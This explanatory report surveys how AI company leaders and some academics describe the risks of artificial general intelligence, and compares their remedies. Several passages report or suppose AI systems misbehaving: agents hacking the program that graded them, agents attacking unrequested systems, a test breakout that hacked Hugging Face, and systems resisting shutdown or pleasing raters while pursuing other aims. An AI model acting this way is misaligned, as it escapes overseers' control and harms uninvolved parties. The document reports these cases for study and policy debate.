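# Risks of artificial general intelligence: what AI leaders have warned of and how other researchers' warnings compare

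## What AGI means and why its builders speak of danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Earlier AI programs each did one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces, whereas an AGI could in principle do any intellectual job that a person can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, are openly trying to build one. Their leaders expect AGI to cure diseases and speed up economic growth. They also warn that it could help people build weapons, escape human control, give a few people dominant power and put many people out of work.

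### What different people mean by AGI

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, traces the term "AGI" to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who introduced it around 2007 to distinguish machines with wide abilities from "narrow" AI. That same year, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg defined the idea more precisely as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind.

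That definition doesn't specify how well the agent must perform. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that breadth and skill are separate. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that, judged by breadth, AGI arrived when AI mastered language. He had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay.

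Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, sets a far higher bar. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. At Davos in January 2026, he said the system would have to produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did, create a new genre of art, and control a body as well as an elite athlete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduces the exchange in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

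Hassabis's colleague Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers everything that human minds achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence is a level above both and far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Legg expects three to six years between minimal and full AGI. He and Hassabis could therefore give dates for "AGI" that are several years apart while expecting AI to develop in the same way.

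Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists its properties. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything that a person can do through a computer, from ordering materials to directing experiments, and could work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, though it could operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Much of its power would come from the number of copies. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million of them. Such a system could come close to superintelligence and still fail Hassabis's standard because it lacked athletic skill.

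These differences surfaced in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and researchers have no generally accepted test. Months earlier, Huang had made a similar claim based on a modest standard, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Legg called the September announcements premature, CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further and has dismissed the whole idea of general intelligence based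 on language models as "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

Most of the hazards do not depend on how AGI is defined. A system that can carry out a serious cyberattack is dangerous even if it could not have discovered general relativity. For each warning, it is more useful to ask which abilities the harm would require and how close current systems are to having them.

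### Where AI stands in December 2026, and when leaders expect AGI

Today's most capable AI models, called frontier models, work as agents, which means they use software tools to pursue a task through many steps with little human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed independent technical checks of the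 proof within a week. Hassabis said in April, however, that AI systems still could not keep learning from new experience as people do, and that their memory and reasoning were unreliable, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

Leaders' expected dates for AGI have moved closer over the past year. Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, of about 2030 in May 2026, and of two to three years in October, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide also reported that he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so his public dates should be treated with some care. Legg long gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and raised the figure to 65% in late November, as the new mathematical results came in. Amodei wrote in January that powerful AI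 could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. In June, Amodei (2026) tied the date to "scaling laws" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These laws describe the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. If they hold for another year or two, he thinks powerful AI is the likely result.

Marcus expects a longer wait, with no AGI this decade. He accepts Hassabis's strict definition and thinks current systems are nowhere near meeting it. He wrote this months before the Riemann proof, which makes it much harder to argue that AI cannot do deep mathematics. But the proof does not refute him, because Hassabis's standard at Davos was to think up a breakthrough conjecture, and this one came from Riemann.

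### The benefits its builders expect

Hassabis puts the likely impact of AGI at perhaps "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He has in mind faster drug discovery, new sources of clean energy, new materials and, possibly, an economy in which resources no longer limit human progress. He offers no calculation for either figure, so both are best read as rough indications of scale.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent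 limits progress and that powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, compressing 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He allows that the speed-up could be larger, but doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. He expects outcomes that include reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

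He grants that the list rests on no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. The step most open to doubt is the one from more talent to faster cures. Inc. Russia, reporting on November's scientific results, said that AI creates a bottleneck by giving scientists ever more results to check and interpret. It added that in physics, chemistry and biology they must still run real experiments, which AI cannot shorten. Amodei's tenfold figure already allows for some of this. The mathematical successes don't show whether it allows for enough, because proofs don't require laboratory experiments.

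### Why the same ability brings hazards

Amodei's fears start from the same premise as his hopes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI captures the power of cognition and so, like the human mind, can bring about great good and great ill. A general system can be turned into a weapon, unlike a chess program, because it takes on whatever task someone sets it and knowledge that serves one purpose also serves related ones. Understanding how proteins attach to human cells, for example, helps in designing both medicines and poisons.

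OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Scientists had relied on specialised biology models for this work and needed expertise to run them. With the general models, researchers could describe in ordinary language where a protein should attach and what shape it should have, and could switch tasks by changing the instructions, without retraining the model. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates for testing, and the general models remained clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure.

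Developers seeking new medicines might build a more capable successor to today's AI systems that could design proteins, order the materials and run a laboratory's software unaided. Google DeepMind (2025) sorts the ways such a system could do harm into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) defines each in one line.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm and the system does what that person wants. For example, a poisoner asks for a toxic protein and the system supplies it, because its safeguards failed or because the poisoner stole a copy that had none.

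Misalignment means that the system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Suppose the developers train the protein designer by rewarding high scores on a binding test. It might come to pursue the score itself, and tamper with the software that calculates it or break into other companies' computers to run more trials. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. People would lose control of such a system if they could no longer correct, stop or direct it.

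Accidents can happen even when the user means no harm and the system is pursuing the intended goal. The protein might do its job but also damage the heart, a side effect that neither the system nor its users checked for.

Structural risk is harm that arises from many actors and systems interacting, rather than from any single culprit or fault. Suppose ten drug companies use AI systems to design proteins, and each cuts its safety checks slightly to keep up with the others. Regulators receive more applications than they can read. A dangerous drug reaches patients, although every system worked as its developers intended and every company behaved much like its rivals.

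Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors that do the same in turn, could increase all of these dangers. An AI protein designer that can write and run software might improve the code that trains its replacement, which would then be better at both designing proteins and writing training code. Safeguards that worked on the original might fail on a third or fourth generation that no person had designed. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, partly because its models still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue. By September, Amodei thought the process had started. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

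Amodei and Hassabis go on building because they think the danger can be managed. Amodei rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed. He thinks they depend on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, and that careful choices can make the risk very small. Hassabis is confident that people can solve the technical problems if they give themselves time, though he concedes that nobody knows what will happen. This belief is convenient for anyone who runs an AI company, but it may still be true. It also explains how one person can promise an age of abundance and warn of disaster in the same essay.

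### Catastrophic and existential harm

People discussing AI risk often fail to distinguish between disasters of very different sizes. A catastrophic harm, such as someone using the protein designer to kill 100,000 people, is on the scale of a war or a pandemic, and humanity could still recover from it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI systems permanently taking power from humanity would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived.

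Amodei writes about both survivable catastrophes and human extinction. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a catastrophe the world could survive. His January essay also considers AI systems that might exterminate humanity. In it he calls misalignment a real risk but denies that theory alone can show such an outcome to be inevitable or even probable. The risk of extinction is harder to estimate than that of smaller harms. Societies can use their long records of poisonings, computer break-ins and lost jobs to reason about larger ones, but they have no record of human extinction, so any probability assigned to it rests heavily on judgement.

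### The kinds of evidence

The leaders' statements show what well-placed people say they fear. Some of them have seen models that the public has not. They also raise money, seek customers and lobby governments, so their statements alone cannot establish whether a danger is real. Theoretical arguments can show only that a harm would follow if certain assumptions hold. Amodei himself complains that people underestimate how easily a clean-sounding story about AI behaviour turns out to be wrong.

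Controlled trials measure how much difference an AI system's help makes by comparing people who have it with people who do not. Their results cover one set of tasks and volunteers, and models that newer ones soon overtake. An incident in a test or in the world proves that something can happen, but is a poor guide to how often, since many incidents become known only when a company discloses them. Economic and social data record changes that have already reached workers and users, but it is hard for economists to separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened in the same years. Surveys show what experts and the public expect and how far they disagree, but a majority of experts can be wrong about a technology that nobody has yet built.

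## What the heads of AI companies have warned of

Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, all warn that AI could help people make biological weapons and that people could lose control of it. But they rank the dangers differently and propose different remedies. Their views also change. In July 2025, for example, Altman worried more about misuse than about loss of control, but by September 2026 loss of control was one of only two dangers he singled out.

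### Demis Hassabis

Malay Mail (2026) reported that Hassabis named two major risks at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Malicious people could exploit AI, and humans could lose control of it. He called for urgent research into the threats and for "smart regulation". He told Bloomberg at the summit that making AI agents more independent makes them more useful, but also raises the risk of losing control because they are more likely to do things their designers never intended. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*, he doubted that existing institutions were strong enough for what was coming and wanted at least minimum international standards because digital technology crosses borders.

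By July, Hassabis had a longer list of dangers, which he arranged in his essay on frontier AI by when he expects them to arrive. He writes that AI already threatens cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological threats may soon follow. Later, developers will need safeguards to keep control of self-improving agents, and will face problems nobody can yet identify. Even if developers solve all of these, societies will have to decide how to share wealth when resources are plentiful, which values to live by and where people will find meaning and purpose. He does not want technologists to settle those questions alone.

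In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an interview published with the essay, Hassabis called today's cyber risks "warning shots". He thought that within 18 months, or by about the start of 2028, models anyone can download might have the same cyber abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. No government could control such models once they had spread. He said the big companies' own future models would be dangerous too.

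His main remedy is a new American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, so that the body could hire leading researchers and pay for the computing power needed for large-scale testing. Most board members would be independent experts.

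The body would choose benchmarks and count any model that scored above a threshold as a frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether or not the public could download it. At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

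This plan addresses some of his fears better than others. Testing before release could catch a model that gives out instructions for a weapon. It would come too late to prevent an accident inside a company, such as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A rule for the American market also cannot stop somebody abroad from downloading an openly published model, which is one of his fears.

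Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. In a speech in Dublin that October, he called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said they were minor only because the systems were not yet very powerful. He said worse incidents could come in 2027 or soon after unless companies and governments did more to secure AI, and he pointed to safety practices in biology and nuclear technology as models. He also thought an international standards body would eventually be necessary. Mint (2026), which reported the speech, identified him as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

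### Dario Amodei

Amodei has published the most detailed list. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to suppose that his "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, and that they are the national security adviser who must assess it. He would worry about five things:

1. Autonomy risks: the country may have hostile aims of its own, and may be able to dominate the world.
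2. Misuse for destruction: if the geniuses obey whoever hires them, terrorists could use them to do far more damage.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or rogue company that controls the country could use it to dominate everybody else.
4. Economic disruption: even a peaceful country could be so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands.
5. Indirect effects: the new technology and wealth could change the world so quickly that societies become unstable.

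The list is useful because solving one problem doesn't solve the others and can even make them worse. An AI system that faithfully obeys its owner poses no autonomy risk, but a terrorist or a dictator would want a system like that.

The numbers do not indicate how much each danger worries him. He writes that people should probably worry substantially more about powerful groups using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to destroy things. Among the kinds of destruction, he fears biological attacks by far the most. Cyberattacks worry him less because they are less likely to kill people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Among the groups that might seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies themselves. He admits that the last is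 awkward for the head of an AI company to say. He does not rank autonomy risks against the seizure of power.

To keep AI systems from acting on harmful aims, Amodei wants developers to train them on a written set of values, examine their inner workings, monitor their behaviour and publish what they find. Anthropic has supported laws in California and New York that require companies to disclose such information. Its written values forbid its models to help make biological weapons. Because users can trick any model into breaking its rules, the company also uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Amodei also supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. To prevent seizures of power, he would deny China advanced chips and give democracies AI for their defence, but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. For the economic risks,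 he proposes better data on job losses, efforts by companies to redeploy staff, philanthropy and, ultimately, higher taxes on the rich. He has no specific remedy for the indirect effects, but hopes that trustworthy AI will help people foresee them.

Amodei acknowledges that these remedies can work against each other. Developers need time to make AI safe, but if democracies take too long, authoritarian states may overtake them. The AI tools that defend a democracy from its enemies could also help its government oppress its own people. A government determined to stop every would-be bioterrorist might build a surveillance state, and mass unemployment could leave the public too angry to deal carefully with other problems. He proposes restricting China's supply of chips to hold back its AI industry, and using the time gained to build AI more carefully. This plan depends on China remaining well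 behind without the chips. It also assumes that companies would use the extra time for safety instead of racing each other, which is why he wants laws that bind them all.

In January he thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He wanted governments to begin with disclosure rules and add stricter ones only as evidence of danger accumulated. By July he was calling for an agency with the power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. Axios noted that he and Hassabis now agreed that Washington should regulate them and differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

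On November 30 he went further and called for a "speed limit" on AI development, chiefly because he thought recursive self-improvement might be near. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had previously argued for 60 days, according to Playtech's *Sam Altman avertizează că AI-ul evoluează prea repede*. The difference suggests that Anthropic thinks it can slow down only so much while its rivals carry on.

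### Sam Altman and OpenAI

When Altman spoke to bankers at a conference on capital rules in July 2025, an audience member asked what kept him awake at night. He described "three sort of scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

His greatest worry was that a hostile group or country would get superintelligence before everyone else had a version strong enough to defend themselves with. The attacker might use it to design a biological weapon, shut down the American power grid or empty people's bank accounts. He was less worried that an AI system would refuse to let people turn it off, though he said this would be a very grave concern if it happened.

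Altman found the remaining danger harder to imagine. He said AI could "accidentally take over the world" without rebelling and without anyone meaning harm, because people came to depend on advice they could not understand. In his chess example, after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a human and a computer playing together were briefly stronger than either alone. Then computers improved so much that the human partner only made the play worse. Altman imagined a president who could do no better than follow a future ChatGPT's recommendations. Each decision to follow them might be right, but together these decisions would transfer much of society's decision-making to a system that people did not fully understand. This is a form of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step. Altman saw early signs of it in young people who told him they couldn't make any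 decision without consulting ChatGPT.

He also warned the bankers that a fraud crisis was approaching because AI could imitate a customer's voice well enough to pass the voice checks that some banks still used to approve large transfers. He was much calmer about jobs. He said that whole classes of work, such as customer support, would disappear but new ones would appear, and that nobody could know how it would turn out.

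In April 2026 he told Axios (2026) that cyberattacks and biological attacks were the two most immediate threats. He called a world-shaking cyberattack within the year "totally possible" and said that terrorists' use of AI to create new pathogens would not remain theoretical for much longer.

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* that day, with a broader list of risks. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) quotes the paper at length. In it, OpenAI warns of lost jobs and disrupted industries, misuse, systems that evade human control, governments that use AI to undermine democracy, and concentrated power and wealth. The company also acknowledges that the gains could go to a small number of companies "like OpenAI", and that AI could harm young people's wellbeing.

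The paper contains 20 proposals, which OpenAI summarised in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Eleven concern the economy. They include a national fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's profits, a shift of taxes from wages towards capital, and benefits that rise automatically when job losses pass a set level. The other nine include audits of the most capable models, a system for reporting accidents and near misses to the authorities, and plans for containing a dangerous AI system that its developers cannot recall. OpenAI described them all as early ideas for discussion and committed itself to few of them.

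By early September, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman's emphasis had changed again. He said that AI companies were "sailing in unknown waters" and would probably have to release models only as fast as they could make them safe. He told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* that his concern came more from the pace of progress than from that incident. He also insisted that things had gone well so far, and called OpenAI's leaders "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism.

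On September 14, Altman wrote that AI progress could go very badly if humanity lost control of the future to AI or if power became concentrated in a single person or company. Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that he also welcomed the prospect of a federal safety framework. He did not list misuse by terrorists and hostile states, his chief fear in 2025. He may have changed his mind, or the lists may differ because he was discussing the most immediate threats in April and the worst outcomes for humanity in September.

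OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a more technical warning eight days earlier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for "extreme caution". He said internal results had made him strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He warned of engineered pathogens, threats to computer security and the possibility that a few people with a large computer could do what once took thousands of experts.

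He also argued that misuse and misalignment would become hard to tell apart. A criminal might train an agent to do harm, and the agent might then go beyond what the criminal wanted and pursue its own aims. This overlap makes it harder to list the two as separate risks, as Amodei does.

Pachocki hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until there were compulsory safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But he also said the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he believes it has no other way to stay at the frontier.

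On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would also have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. Altman had made a similar point to the bankers when he described a president who follows advice he cannot justify with reasons of his own.

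The proposal needs a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its progress on the measure, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A single number would make it easier to compare companies. However, predicting text well is not dangerous in itself, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He hasn't said how much smarter than people a system should be allowed to become, and thinks society will have to decide.

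### Mustafa Suleyman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg

Mustafa Suleyman, writing as head of Microsoft AI in August 2025, worried about systems that merely seem conscious. He feared that many people would believe such systems were conscious and campaign for AI to have rights, and he urged companies not to design products that encourage that belief. That November he asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep growing smarter than people, and proposed building AI for particular purposes, such as medicine, with firm limits on its independence. Mint reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Dublin summit in October 2026 that rogue AI behaviour had made it a "sobering year" and that the industry needed to get over its "allergy" to regulation.

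Elon Musk has spoken more bluntly of extinction, and in February 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. He favors building an AI system that cares about discovering the truth, because he thinks it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This is a much weaker safeguard than the others proposed, because a curious system might want to study people without caring whether they are free or happy. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

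Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said less about danger. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it let the public download. His main fear was that companies would use superintelligence to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on handouts. His alternative was a personal superintelligence for everyone, which Meta planned to sell.

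### How the lists compare

The table compares the three leaders who have set out full lists of dangers. "Main" means a leader included the danger among his chief concerns or ranked it explicitly. "Brief" means he mentioned it in passing or as one example of something else. A dash means he did not raise it in the statements described above.

| Hazard | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
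| Cyberattacks | Main: already here | Brief: less worrying than biology | Main: one of the two most immediate threats (April 2026) |
| Biological weapons | Main: may come soon | Main: by far the most worrying form of destruction | Main: one of the two most immediate threats (April 2026) |
| Nuclear threats | Main: may come soon | Brief | – |
| Loss of control | Main: on the horizon | Main: first of five categories, but not ranked first | Main: below misuse in 2025, one of two chief dangers in September 2026 |
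| Seizure or concentration of power | – | Main: probably worse than destruction by individuals | Main: one of two chief dangers in September 2026 |
| Job losses and inequality | Brief: a need for new economic models | Main: one of five categories | Brief in 2025; first on the list in OpenAI's April 2026 paper |
| Dependence on AI advice | – | Brief: an example of indirect effects | Main: one of three categories (2025) |
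| Unforeseen effects | Brief | Main: one of five categories | – |
| Loss of purpose | Brief: a question for all of society | Brief: an example of indirect effects | – |
| Fraud | – | – | Brief: in reply to a question from a bank regulator |

All three men treat biological weapons and loss of control as main concerns. They differ most over the concentration of power, which Amodei and Altman both consider a leading danger. Amodei worries most about the Chinese state, and Altman about a single person or company. Hassabis complains of an intense commercial and geopolitical race, but his concern is that it leaves too little time for safety, and he does not discuss what the winner might do. His standards body reflects this, since its tests would deal with what a model can do and hardly at all with who owns it.

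### How much weight the warnings deserve

The heads of AI companies know things that outsiders do not. In the September interview, Altman asked people to take his word that OpenAI had much more capable models coming. His claim was more than salesmanship. Within a week, the company announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts.

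OpenAI has also published some of the internal evidence behind its warnings about recursive self-improvement. In mid-August its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding technical help sessions for researchers because AI agents now handled much of that work. Yet agents usually needed a person to step in at least once to complete a job lasting four to eight hours, Fortune (2026) reported. This evidence supports Pachocki's claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but it does not show that AI can soon do the research alone.

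A leader's inside knowledge is less useful for questions about society. He can use it to predict what his next model will do, but not how employers, voters or generals will react. Altman has acknowledged this about jobs. Amodei made a political judgement when he put the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups that might seize power, and readers can assess it as they would anyone else's. He also has a commercial stake in it, because the chip controls he recommends would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

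Critics often say that the warnings are marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Axios observed that Altman had every reason to exaggerate in order to raise money at a higher valuation. OpenAI's April paper drew particular suspicion. Salvaggio's *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026) linked it to growing competition and pressure from the company's approaching stock market listing. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* (2026) described it as an attempt to please the party that might win the midterm elections. Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that others called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

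Regulation can also serve a company's interests. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis proposed his standards body the following month and described the episode as a wake-up call. An AI company might reasonably prefer predictable tests that its own staff helped design over sudden orders from Washington. Hassabis also expects companies to find it prestigious to have a model classed as "frontier".

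The most specific accusation came from Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid their lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI had proposed audits in April, and Pachocki had just recommended a network of auditors. The company replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly, but this does not address Bores's accusation. OpenAI might consistently favour one federal standard over many state ones, but until a federal standard exists, defeating the state proposals leaves the public without compulsory audits.

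The best reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that some companies have acted on them at the expense of their own business. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic has postponed its next model. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* shares the suspicion that technology companies act in their own interest, but points out that Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

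These costs make it hard to believe that the leaders are only pretending to be afraid, but they don't prove that the fears are justified, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Amodei's warnings also haven't obviously hurt his business. He reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when he publicly disagreed with the government about AI policy.

Self-interest explains some warnings much better than others. A claim that superintelligence is near makes the company building it look impressive. It is harder to see what OpenAI gains when Altman says that young people rely too much on ChatGPT, or what Anthropic gains when Amodei writes that AI companies could use their products to brainwash millions of users. These warnings deserve more trust than predictions of superintelligence because they give customers and regulators a reason to be wary of the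 speaker's own company.

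## Warnings and dissent from other researchers

University researchers gain less than company heads from telling people that AI is powerful, so their warnings are a partial check on whether the company heads exaggerate. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most eminent academics, also fear that people will lose control of AI. They disagree with the company heads mainly about whether anyone should be racing to build superintelligence. Other researchers think the danger is overstated, or that focusing on it distracts from harm AI is already doing.

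### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. He most fears AI that becomes much smarter than people and does not need them. At lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Hinton thinks this produces systems that give answers people like but may not pursue the goals people intended. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity.

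Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes Hinton as saying that people's misuse of AI accounts for most of its risks and all of the short-term ones. He also expects mass unemployment alongside soaring profits, which he blames on capitalism rather than AI. In November he warned of a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, according to Booth (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*. Few warnings about AI come with so close a deadline. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reported that he compared the Hugging Face break-in to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and said a "Chernobyl" would follow. By that he meant an attack that causes a massive power cut or shuts down the financial system for a week.

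Hassabis and Amodei would agree with much of this, but Hinton wants a different response. He is glad that Anthropic talks about the dangers, but he doubts that the company should press on for fear that China will get there first, and he would rather slow everybody down. He thinks that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg understand the risks but prefer the money. He wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to make companies show statistically that a model does more good than harm before they release it. This test is much harder than the one Hassabis proposes, which would check for particular dangerous skills. It may be too hard, since people use a general-purpose model for countless things and nobody has a way to add up the good and the harm. In October Hinton also joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating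 alien beings’*.

Hinton hopes developers can build superintelligent AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. International Business Times' *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method for doing this. Hinton's criticism of current training applies here too, because a system that learns to please people by seeming to care may not care.

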